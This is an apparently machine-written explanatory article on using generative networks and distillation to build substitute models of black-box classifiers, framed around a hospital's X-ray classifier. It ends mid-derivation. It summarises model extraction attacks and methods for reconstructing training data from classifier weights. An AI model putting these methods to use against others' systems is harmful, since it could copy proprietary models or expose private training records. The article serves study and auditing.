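# Using generative adversarial networks to synthesise substitute training data for model extraction and explanation

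## Black-box models, substitute models and generative adversarial networks

A hospital may have the right to run a diagnostic classifier without having any of the records the vendor used to train it. The staff can submit a chest X-ray and get a diagnosis. They would also like to know which features of an image affect the result and for which patients the classifier is wrong. Because the vendor keeps the training images, the staff cannot take the obvious approach of running those images through the classifier and looking for patterns in its answers.

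One way to obtain the missing inputs is to generate them. A neural network called the *generator* turns random numbers into artificial inputs, the classifier labels them, and the labelled inputs are used to train a second model. The classifier under study is called the *target model* (also victim, teacher or black box). The second model is called a *substitute model* (also student, clone or shadow model), and a substitute simple enough for a person to read, such as a small decision tree, is called a *surrogate*.

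The hospital's position is common. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public decision summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. The makers of 612 devices (88.6%) had put no testing or validation data online, and 368 summaries gave no sample size. By December 5, 2025, the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI devices, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. In Europe, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* found no public information about training data collection for most of the certified radiology products it surveyed.

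A widely used sepsis model shows why a hospital might care about black-box models. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores a patient's risk from 0 to 100 and was in use at 731 hospitals in August 2025. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. The model is only partly a black-box example, because all four health systems in the study had fine-tuned it on their own past patients and so held some of its training data.

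### Outputs and access

A classifier with $K$ classes computes one raw score per class, the *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the X-ray classifier has the classes normal, pneumonia and effusion, and computes the logits 2, 1 and 0 for an image. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the system returns only the word "normal", its output is a *hard label*.

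Each step loses information. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a user who sees the probabilities can recover the logits only up to an unknown added constant. The hard label loses far more, since an image with probability 0.67 for a class and one with 0.99 for that class get the same label.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines *black-box access* as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. *White-box access* adds the weights, internal activations and gradients, which indicate how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. *Grey-box access* covers anything in between.

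Papers differ on where black-box, grey-box and white-box access begin and end. That 2024 paper puts sampling probabilities under grey-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does the same with log-probabilities. Research on copying classifiers is looser. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a methodological study of that research, treats both hard labels and class probabilities as outputs a queried service may return. Papers also differ on whether white-box access includes the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves it out. The narrower usage fits the problem here better, because someone can have all of a model's weights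 without any of its training data.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

The standard technique for fitting one model to another's outputs is *distillation*. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave it that name and its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted a small network to do the work of a large one, or of a group of networks. They ran a collection of inputs, the *transfer set*, through the large model and trained the small model to reproduce the large model's output probabilities.

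A model learns more from probabilities than from labels. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives the intuition that an image with high probabilities for several classes probably lies near a boundary between them, which a label alone would not show. But a well-trained network often puts nearly all the probability on one class, and the informative differences among the rest become too small to affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided the logits by a *temperature* $T$ before applying the softmax. At $T=4$, the probabilities in the X-ray example change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25.

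Write $p_i^{(T)}$ for the target's softened probabilities on an input $x$, $q_i^{(T)}$ for the substitute's, and $y$ for the true class. The loss is then

$$L(x) = -\,\alpha\,T^2 \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\log q_y^{(1)}$$

The first term is small when the substitute matches the target, and the second is small when it gives the true class a high probability. The factor $T^2$ compensates for gradients that shrink as $1/T^2$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a much lower weight on the true labels.

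Artificial inputs have no true labels, so the second term disappears and the substitute learns only from the target's answers. If the target returns probabilities at temperature 1, raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one gives the softened version. If it returns only a hard label $c$, the loss reduces to $-\log q_c^{(1)}$.

The 2015 experiments used MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's output probabilities, softened at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

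A second test is more relevant to the hospital. The researchers trained the small network on a transfer set with every 3 removed. It still recognised most of the 1,010 threes in the test set, making 133 errors on them and 206 overall. Raising a single number, the network's bias towards the class 3, cut the total to 109 errors, 14 of them on threes. With a transfer set of only 7s and 8s, the error rate was 47.3%, and a similar correction reduced it to 13.2%.

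A transfer set can therefore have large gaps and still pass on much of the target's behaviour. However, the hospital could not use the same method unchanged, because the researchers chose the corrections using performance on a complete, labelled test set, and the inputs they kept were genuine digits from the original training data.

### Two senses of "model extraction"

In security research, *model extraction* is an attack that aims to replicate a target model's functionality, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. The copy can be as opaque as the original, as long as it behaves the same way. Oliynyk and her co-authors gathered 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models, 47 of them about image classifiers.

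Work on interpretability uses "model extraction" in a second sense, to mean deriving from an opaque model a surrogate that a person can follow. The hospital wants this kind of extraction. A surrogate that nobody can read fails this purpose, but some loss of agreement with the original model may be acceptable if the result is a short list of rules. Distillation can also produce readable surrogates. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) applies it to models that a bank's staff can inspect.

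Both kinds of substitute model learn from pairs of inputs and answers, so both need inputs to send to the target. Trying every possible input is infeasible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. Almost all of them look like static, and the target's answers to static may have little to do with its answers to X-rays.

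How much the choice of query data matters depends on the task. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) copied a classifier that was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They queried it with *proxy data*, meaning real data from another source. Photographs from CIFAR-100, a benchmark drawn from the same parent collection, gave a substitute with 93.5% accuracy. Pictures of house numbers gave 66.6% at best, and handwritten digits no more than 37.2%. When the target was a classifier that read house numbers, however, random inputs were enough for over 84%. The researchers suspect that reading house numbers is easier to learn. Diagnosis is presumably one of the harder tasks, though their experiments included no medical images.

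By 2025, it had become standard to sort this research by the source of the queries. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish data from the original distribution, data from the same problem domain, unrelated data, and no real data.

### Accuracy and fidelity

The percentages above are *accuracy*, the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true label. The other common measure is *fidelity*, the share on which the substitute gives the same answer as the target. For a target $f$, a substitute $\hat f$, and $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

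$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ten patient records are enough to pull the two apart. In the table P stands for pneumonia and N for normal.

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
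|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | P | P | P | P | P | N | N | N | N | N | | |
| Target model | P | P | P | P | N | N | N | N | N | P | 80% | |
| Substitute A | P | P | P | N | P | N | N | N | P | N | 80% | 60% |
| Substitute B | P | P | P | N | N | N | N | N | N | P | 70% | 90% |

Substitute A has the same accuracy as the target but misclassifies different patients. Substitute B is less accurate but much more faithful, because it repeats both of the target's mistakes. If the hospital wants to understand why the target missed the pneumonia in record 5, A can't help, because it classified that patient correctly. Someone who only wants a good classifier would prefer A.

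Fidelity and accuracy can differ only to a limited extent, because two models must agree on every input that both classify correctly. Fidelity is therefore at least the sum of the two accuracies minus one. Here that minimum is 60%, and A's fidelity equals it. On an easy benchmark, where both models might reach 98% accuracy, they must agree on at least 96% of the inputs, so the measures can differ very little. Fidelity also requires no true labels, so one can compute it on artificial inputs, but the result then describes agreement on those inputs and may not hold for real patients.

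### Generative adversarial networks

If real inputs are unavailable, the natural tool is a network that makes realistic ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, showed how to train one by setting it against a second network. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, the *latent vector*, and computes an artificial input $G(z)$. The *discriminator* $D$ takes an input and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. Training adjusts them in opposite directions on a single objective:

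$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first expectation averages over real samples and the second over generated ones. The discriminator maximises the sum by assigning high probabilities to real samples and low ones to generated samples. The generator can affect only the second term, which it lowers by producing samples that the discriminator assigns high probabilities.

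Training alternates between the two networks. The training program first draws a batch of latent vectors and a batch of real examples, and moves the discriminator's weights one step up the gradient of the objective. It then draws new latent vectors and moves the generator's weights one step down. The generator's gradient passes through the discriminator, so each update depends on how the discriminator's output would change if the artificial image changed slightly. Early in training, the discriminator's output for crude artificial images is so close to zero that this gradient almost vanishes. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) therefore recommends training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same equilibrium but gives a stronger gradient early on.

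The paper also proves what the game should lead to. For a fixed generator whose samples have the distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

An image three times as common in the data as among the generated samples would score 0.75. Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The optimal generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not guaranteed for real networks.

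The best-known failure of GANs is *mode collapse*, in which the generator maps many different latent vectors to the same output or to a few similar ones. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, and gives the example of a generator that produces many images of the same dog from different angles. It attributes the problem to the order in which the two networks are optimised. If the discriminator is fixed, the generator does best by mapping every latent vector to the point the discriminator scores highest. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, and the generator moves to another. In a toy experiment with several clusters of points, the generator cycled between clusters and never covered them all at once. Researchers had partial remedies by 2016, including a discriminator that compares each sample with the rest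 of its batch to detect when samples are too similar.

### Training a generator without real samples

The first expectation in the objective is an average over real samples, which an ordinary GAN gets from the distribution it imitates. The hospital has no such samples, so its discriminator would have no genuine X-rays to compare with the artificial ones, and the proof that the generator reaches $p_{\text{data}}$ no longer applies. The training signal has to come from another source, and the main candidate is the target model's output.

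In Truong and colleagues' method, the target and substitute models together replace the discriminator, and the generator is trained to find inputs on which they disagree. Its goal therefore shifts whenever the substitute improves, unlike in an ordinary GAN, where the generator learns to match a fixed distribution. Mode collapse is also harder to notice because there is no real dataset against which to compare the variety of the generated inputs.

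In the 1990s researchers extracted if-then rules and small decision trees from trained neural networks to make the networks readable. In 2006 Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil compressed large groups of models into single small networks, and *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) describes the distillation of Hinton and his co-authors as similar in principle. GANs were introduced in 2014. From about 2019, researchers working on *data-free distillation* combined these two lines of work, using a generator to replace a transfer set that was too large or too confidential to share. A model's owner usually does the distilling and can compute gradients through the target. In 2020 Truong's group, and Kariyappa and colleagues in parallel, extended the idea to targets with black-box access, where the generator's gradient must be estimated from further queries.

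## What a classifier's outputs say about its training data

If the hospital trained a generator against its X-ray classifier, the staff would want to know how the generated images relate to the X-rays the vendor used to train the classifier. Saying that the images come from "the distribution the model has learned" could mean several things.

It can mean the distribution of the training inputs, $p(x)$, which describes how common each kind of X-ray was in the vendor's collection. It can also mean the set of inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. *Interpretability of Blackbox ML Models through Dataview Extraction and Shadow Model creation* (Patir, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) calls this set the model's *data view* and defines it with a confidence threshold of 70%. Or it can mean a probability density computed from the classifier's logits.

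The classifier gives $p(y|x)$, the probability of each diagnosis $y$ for a given image $x$. To find out whether the vendor's collection included many children, the hospital would need $p(x)$, the distribution of images in that collection. The region where the classifier is confident doesn't show how often each kind of image appeared in the collection.

### One classifier, many datasets

The joint distribution of images and diagnoses is a product:

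$$p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x)$$

An ordinary classifier estimates only the first factor. Replacing $p(x)$ with any other distribution of images gives another valid joint distribution with the same ideal classifier. Suppose one vendor collects X-rays from intensive care and another from routine check-ups. If images that look the same have the same chance of showing pneumonia in both places, the ideal classifiers for the two collections agree on every image.

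A case with one number in place of an image makes this exact. Take two equally common classes. In class 1 the number $x$ has a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $m$, and in class 0 it has mean $-m$ and the same variance. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{p(y=1|x)}{p(y=0|x)} = \frac{(x+m)^2-(x-m)^2}{2m} = \frac{4mx}{2m} = 2x$$

and so

$$p(y=1|x) = \sigma(2x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

The $m$ has cancelled. Every positive value of $m$ gives a different dataset and the same classifier.

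| $m$ | Class means | Standard deviation | Share of data labelled with at least 70% confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | ±0.25 | 0.5 | 45% | 69% |
| 1 | ±1 | 1 | 80% | 84% |
| 4 | ±4 | 2 | 98% | 98% |

The classifier is at least 70% confident wherever $x$ is more than 0.42 away from zero. This region is the same in every row, but it contains less than half of the data in one row and nearly all of it in another. It also has no outer limit, and the classifier is practically certain even at $x=1{,}000$, a value none of these datasets would ever contain. The point $x=4$ is a class mean in the last row, but in the first row it lies 7.5 standard deviations from the nearer class mean.

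More queries do not help, because the answers at each $x$ are the same for every row. Knowing that the two classes are equally common does not help either, since that holds for every $m$. If the vendor published an accuracy of 84%, a reader could work out that $m=1$, but only if they already knew that the data came from two normal distributions of this form. White-box access adds nothing here, because a logistic regression fitted to enough data from any row would have a weight of 2 and a bias of 0.

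The argument applies to an ideal classifier. A real one only approximates $p(y|x)$, and its errors may depend on where its training examples lay, so its outputs can contain some information about those examples. Inferring $p(x)$ from a classifier's outputs still requires assuming something about the data that the outputs do not contain.

### Computing a density from the logits

There is a way to get a density over inputs out of any classifier. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed treating the logits as if they described images and labels jointly. Write $f_y(x)$ for the logit of class $y$. Their definition is

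$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is an unknown constant that makes the total probability one. An *energy-based model* is one that defines a density in this way, by giving each input a score called the energy and assigning high density to low energy. Here the energy is $-\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$. Dividing the first expression by the second gives back the softmax, so the density is consistent with the classifier's probabilities.

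However, the probabilities do not determine the implied density. Adding 5 to each of the X-ray's logits of 2, 1 and 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the sum of the logits' exponentials from 11.1 to 1,648, so an image with the higher logits has an implied density 148 times as high.

The amount added to every logit can also vary from image to image. Adding any function $c(x)$ leaves the class probabilities unchanged but multiplies the implied density by $e^{c(x)}$, up to normalisation, so a suitable $c(x)$ can produce any density.

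The one-number example shows how much depends on this. The logits $x$ and $-x$ give the classifier $\sigma(2x)$. Their exponentials, $e^x+e^{-x}$, grow without limit in both directions, so no constant $Z$ can make them into a density. Now add $-x^2/2m$ to both logits. Completing the square gives

$$e^{x-x^2/2m} + e^{-x-x^2/2m} = e^{m/2}\left(e^{-(x-m)^2/2m}+e^{-(x+m)^2/2m}\right)$$

which is, up to a constant, the mixture of two normal distributions from which the data came. So the term that distinguishes one row of the table from another is precisely the term that cancels in the softmax.

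Ordinary training minimises $-\log p(y|x)$, which depends only on the class probabilities, so it doesn't constrain $c(x)$. The network's architecture and starting weights still give $c(x)$ some value, but that value need not reflect how common $x$ was in the training data. A user who sees only probabilities can't compute the implied density, because the unknown constant in the logits may differ between images.

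Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that they had found a "generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model", but they had to add a term for $\log p(x)$ to the training to make it a good one. This term raises the implied density of real images and lowers that of images sampled from the model. Each sample takes a series of noisy gradient steps, starting from random pixels or an earlier sample.

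On CIFAR-10 the resulting network was 92.9% accurate, against 95.8% for a standard classifier. Its images scored slightly better than those of a contemporary GAN on one measure of quality (an Inception Score of 8.76 against 8.59) and clearly worse on another (a Fréchet Inception Distance of 38.4 against 25.5, where lower is better). Training often diverged and had to be restarted. It also required the real CIFAR-10 images throughout, and the hospital does not have the real training data.

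In the same paper, the researchers started from noise and altered the pixels until a classifier gave the class "car" a probability above 0.9. The images still looked like unstructured noise when they used the standard classifier, but features of cars appeared when they used the network with the extra training term. A generator that only has to make a standard classifier confident can therefore succeed without producing anything that resembles the classifier's training data.

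Confidence is still somewhat informative when the inputs are real photographs. In another test, the standard classifier was more confident on a random CIFAR-10 image than on a random picture of a house number 93% of the time (chance would be 50%). This fell to 85% against CIFAR-100 photographs and 62% against celebrity faces. But these comparisons used photographs taken for other purposes, whereas a generator searches for images that make the classifier confident, so its case is much closer to the noise experiment.

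### What the weights can add

The logistic regression above had two parameters, and neither depended on $m$. Modern networks often have more weights than there are numbers in their training data and can memorise individual examples. *Generator Born from Classifier* (Yu and Wang, 2023) therefore looks for information about $p(x)$ in the weights.

Their method depends on a result about gradient descent that Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, established around 2020. Once a network labels every training example correctly, training can keep reducing the loss just by scaling up the weights. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles down. For a network with two classes, labelled $y=\pm1$, and a single output $\Phi(\theta;x)$, the limiting direction (suitably scaled) satisfies

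$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta;x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, and the gradient measures how the output for training example $x_i$ would change if each weight changed slightly. An example's *margin* is how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is zero unless $x_i$ has the smallest margin in the training set. The weights are thus a weighted sum of contributions from the most borderline training examples. With the weights in hand, one can treat this as a system of equations in which the $x_i$ are the unknowns.

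In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) tried to recover training examples directly from a classifier's weights. With a training set of 20 points on a circle, in two alternating classes, they recovered all 20 with a little noise. They then trained two classifiers on 500 images each, one to separate odd from even handwritten digits and the other vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. They recovered dozens of the training images, somewhat noisy but recognisable as particular pictures.

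The comparison method, *model inversion*, searches for inputs that push the output to an extreme, so it relies on what the outputs contain. It found 7 of the 20 points on the circle. On the image classifiers, it converged to blurry pictures typical of a class. This is decent evidence that weights can hold much more information about individual training examples than outputs do.

The conditions favoured reconstruction, though. The networks were small, with three fully connected layers, and were trained for a million passes over the data, until the loss was below 0.000001. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts, and they became harder to obtain as the training set grew. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time, were more difficult, and Haim's team left them for later work.

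Each experiment produced 100,000 candidate images. The researchers found the best ones by comparing the candidates with the real training set, which the hospital could not do.

Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to other loss functions. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) applied it to classifiers built on networks already trained on other data. The same study found that larger training sets and smaller models made recovery harder. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), as of October 2025 all of these reconstructions had involved at most a few thousand training examples and mostly simple, fully connected networks. A commercial X-ray classifier would probably fall well outside that range.

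### A generator trained on the weights

Yu and Wang used the same kind of equation for a different purpose. They wanted to train a generator, without any real data, to produce new samples from the training distribution. They reasoned that the classifier performs well on the true data and that gradient descent on that data would lead to the classifier's actual weights, so they trained the generator to produce data with both properties.

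The generator turns random numbers and a class label into an image, and a second network computes a multiplier for that image. One part of the loss compares the classifier's weights with the average weighted gradient over a batch of generated images. The other part requires every generated image to sit at the smallest margin. That margin depends on the missing training set, so the method learns it too.

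The method relies on fairly strong assumptions. The user needs all the weights and a rough idea of how common each class was in the training data. The classifier must label all of that data correctly, and training must have continued until the direction of the weights settled. The theory also requires that scaling the weights in certain proportions multiplies the outputs by a constant. Many common architectures satisfy this, including convolutional networks and networks with normalisation layers, so in principle the method covers more kinds of network than the 2022 reconstruction.

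The experiments were small. The first used 18 points on a circle, in three classes, and the generated points gathered around the real ones with some scatter. When Yu and Wang trained a classifier on only half of the points, its predicted regions extended well beyond those points, but the generator's samples stayed near them. In this experiment, the training data could be located much more precisely from the weights than from the predicted regions.

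One image classifier learned from 500 handwritten digits, 50 of each kind. Others learned to separate faces by a single attribute, such as male or female, from 100 celebrity photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. All were three-layer fully connected networks. The generator produced recognisable digits and faces. The paper compares generated images with their nearest training images, chosen by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images.

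A close nearest neighbour is evidence that a generated image resembles something in the training set, but not that the generator covers the whole set or produces different kinds of image in the right proportions. The proportions are particularly open to doubt because the loss depends on the average of each image's gradient times its multiplier. If the generator made one style of 7 more often, and the second network reduced that style's multiplier to compensate, the average would not change. The condition also concerns only images on the margin. So even if the method worked perfectly, it might identify the borderline training examples without showing how common they were, and $p(x)$ would remain undetermined.

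### Do the weights fix the training data?

The true training data satisfies the equations, but other data might also satisfy them. Haim and colleagues noted that they had no proof that the solution was unique and could not fully explain why their search found real images.

In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that solutions are far from unique for two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation, where each neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same neurons stay active, the gradient varies linearly with the input. One can therefore split a training example into two others on opposite sides of it, dividing its multiplier between them so that the sum is unchanged. One can also merge two examples that activate the same neurons.

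If the training examples leave some direction of the input space unused, the false solutions can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. For example, most handwritten-digit images have black borders. If a border pixel is black in every training image, the equations allow one reconstructed image in which that pixel is impossibly bright and another in which it is equally far below black. Someone who knows the range of valid pixel values can rule these out, and Haim's team used that range. Refael and colleagues regard such prior knowledge as essential. When they added 0.5 to every training pixel and did not use this information in the reconstruction, the results kept only vague features of a few images. When they added 5, the reconstruction failed entirely.

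The hospital knows what an X-ray looks like and what values its pixels can take, so this objection would not rule out its approach. But the result means that the person making a reconstruction supplies some of what makes it look right.

The two groups also reach different conclusions about longer training, though these may not directly conflict. Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions. Refael and colleagues argue that a network closer to the theoretical limit is less vulnerable, but their claim is about reconstruction without prior knowledge, where there is more room for false solutions as the network converges.

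Whether the weights determine the training examples uniquely also depends on the activation function. In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks whose activation is a power of the input. With a linear activation, the weights determine only a single weighted sum of the training examples. With a squared activation, they determine only a matrix of weighted products. With a cubic or higher power, they can determine every example on the margin if the examples are linearly independent and have unit length, and the network is wide enough.

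The paper calls the required width moderate, but its condition for cubes implies at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons for inputs with $d$ values. For a 28-by-28-pixel digit, that is 307,720 neurons, while Haim's networks had 1,000 in each hidden layer. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so narrower networks might also determine their data. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (May 2026) still described the question of when reconstruction is theoretically possible as open.

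The equation above applies to networks trained with gradient descent, and other optimisers lead to different conditions. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) derives versions for Adam and Muon and tests them on classifiers trained on 500 images. In the main experiments, Muon gave the clearest reconstructions and plain gradient descent gave coarser ones, though this order changed with the architecture and the size of the training set. Reconstructions from networks trained with Adam were largely unrecognisable.

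Habani and colleagues argue that their attack failed because the condition for Adam involves only which weights are largest in magnitude, and their signs. Under mild assumptions, this condition gives at most one equation per training example on the margin. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, that is at most 500 equations for about 1.5 million unknown pixel values. They do not claim that Adam guarantees privacy, since a different attack might succeed.

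## Generators trained on the model's outputs alone

Solving for the training examples requires all of a model's weights, and even then the answer may not be unique. A less ambitious approach is to train a generator to produce inputs that the target model classifies confidently, wherever they lie in the input space. Patir and colleagues did this in 2020 to collect a model's data view. They used tables describing animals, diabetes patients, phones, incomes and purchases, and they wanted a final model that a person could read. The study is therefore close to the hospital's problem, although it involved no X-rays.

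### One generator per class

The method trains a separate generator for each class. For the class "diabetes" it works like this:

1. The researchers connect a new generator to the input of the target model and freeze the target's weights.
2. The generator turns a batch of random latent vectors into artificial patient records, and the target computes its class probabilities for each record.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with a fixed goal of 0.99 for diabetes and 0 for every other class.
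4. It passes the error back through the target and adjusts the generator's weights. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. The trained generator produces records, and a filter keeps those that the target assigns to diabetes with at least 70% confidence.
6. Once every class has its records (10,000 each in the main experiments), the researchers train a surrogate on all of them, such as a decision tree.

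The frozen target model replaces a GAN's discriminator, but it was not trained to tell real records from artificial ones, and it doesn't change in response to the generator's output.

Step 4 needs more than the target's answers. For a generated record $x=G(z)$, with target probabilities $p$, loss $L$ and generator weights $\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

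The middle factor describes how the target's probabilities change when the record changes slightly. Computing it exactly requires the target's weights. Patir and colleagues assumed only "oracle access", meaning queries and answers, but they had built the target models themselves and could run the error back through them. With strict black-box access, the hospital would have to estimate the middle factor from many extra queries, as Truong's group did for image classifiers.

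The study also tested hill climbing, which needs only the target model's outputs. It starts from a random record, tries changes, and keeps those that raise the model's confidence in a chosen class.

### How the generators compared with hill climbing

The table shows the fidelity of surrogates trained on three kinds of data. Where the first column has two figures, the second is for a separate target model, which was trained on rescaled data for the generator experiment.

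| Dataset | Original training data | Hill climbing | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 95.23% | 95.23% | 95.23% |
| Diabetes | 72.72% / 80.51% | 84.41% | 81.81% |
| Phone prices | 84.75% | 92.25% | 62.74% |
| Income | 83.49% / 83.70% | 98.66% | 93.59% |
| Purchases, 30 features, 2 classes | 95.36% | 85.17% | 71.07% |
| Purchases, 20 features, 5 classes | 90.94% | 93.96% | 58.63% |

Hill climbing did better than the generators on every dataset except the animals, where they tied. Yet the accompanying text cites this table as evidence that the generators gave better fidelity than hill climbing. It also claims that surrogates trained on the data view consistently beat those trained on the original data. That is nearly true for hill climbing, but with the generators, the surrogates did worse on three of the six datasets.

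Patir and colleagues do not state which records they used to measure fidelity. Every diabetes figure corresponds to a whole number of records out of 154, a fifth of the 768 in the dataset. The phone figures similarly fit 400 records out of 2,000. These figures therefore probably describe real records held out from training. If so, the generators' advantage over the original diabetes data (81.81% against 80.51%) is a difference of two patients.

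Other rows do not fit this explanation. On the income data, the target was 84.24% accurate and the hill-climbing surrogate 74.5%, so they must disagree on at least 9.74% of the records. Fidelity can therefore be at most 90.26%, but the reported figure is 98.66%. For purchases with 30 features, accuracies of 96.35% and 93.70% imply a fidelity of at least 90.05%, but the reported figure is 85.17%. Either the researchers measured fidelity and accuracy on different records in these rows, or some of the figures are wrong.

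The purchase data allowed a more systematic test, because the researchers could choose how many products to include as features and how many customer groups to use as classes. With 15 features, the number of classes had opposite effects on the two methods:

| Classes | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | 93.28% | 99.01% | 99.47% | 99.73% |
| Generators | 74.71% | 59.63% | 29.03% | 27.99% |

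The text states that more classes do not reduce fidelity, which holds only for hill climbing. With two classes and a growing number of features, hill climbing was the method that deteriorated:

| Features | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | 100% | 85.01% | 81.11% | 75.91% | 67.58% | 52.13% |
| Generators | 100% | 72.94% | 71% | 73.08% | 72% | 71.59% |

Patir and colleagues suggest that hill climbing produces many records that differ only in unimportant features. They attribute the generators' steadier results to the generator network growing with the number of features. The surrogate may instead have given every record the same label, which would also score about 72% if the target put 72% of records in that class. The paper does not report the class shares, so one can't rule this out.

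Generators were much faster than hill climbing, taking 0.00004 seconds per record against 0.03 on the income data, and 0.000075 against 0.007 on the diabetes data. A generator would produce 10,000 income records in 0.4 seconds, so the figures almost certainly exclude the time needed to train it. Hill climbing would take five minutes, which is hardly a serious obstacle.

### The diabetes surrogates

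The diabetes experiments produced a decision tree with glucose at its root, and the researchers concluded that glucose was the most important feature. The root is weak evidence of this, because it also depends on how the generated records vary. The paper doesn't specify whether the records came from hill climbing or from a generator.

Permutation importance gave somewhat better support. It measures how much a model's accuracy falls when the values of one feature are shuffled among the records. The researchers applied it to both the target model and the surrogate, and found the same four leading features in each: glucose, blood pressure, insulin and age.

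They also used formal concept analysis, which groups records by the yes-or-no properties they share and derives rules from the groups. One rule was that a blood pressure between 60 and 90 and an age between 20 and 60 imply no diabetes. Taken literally, this rule classifies a large share of adults as non-diabetic, whatever their glucose level. The researchers derived the rules from generated records, so a rule can hold for all of those records and still fail for real patients. The abstract of the conference version, *Interpretability of Black Box Models Through Data-View Extraction and Shadow Model Creation* (2020), mentions only decision trees and permutation importance.

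### Why the generator can repeat one record

The one-feature classifier $\sigma(2x)$ from the previous section is enough to show the main weakness. A generator for class 1 must find an $x$ for which the classifier returns 0.99:

$$\sigma(2x) = 0.99 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 2.30$$

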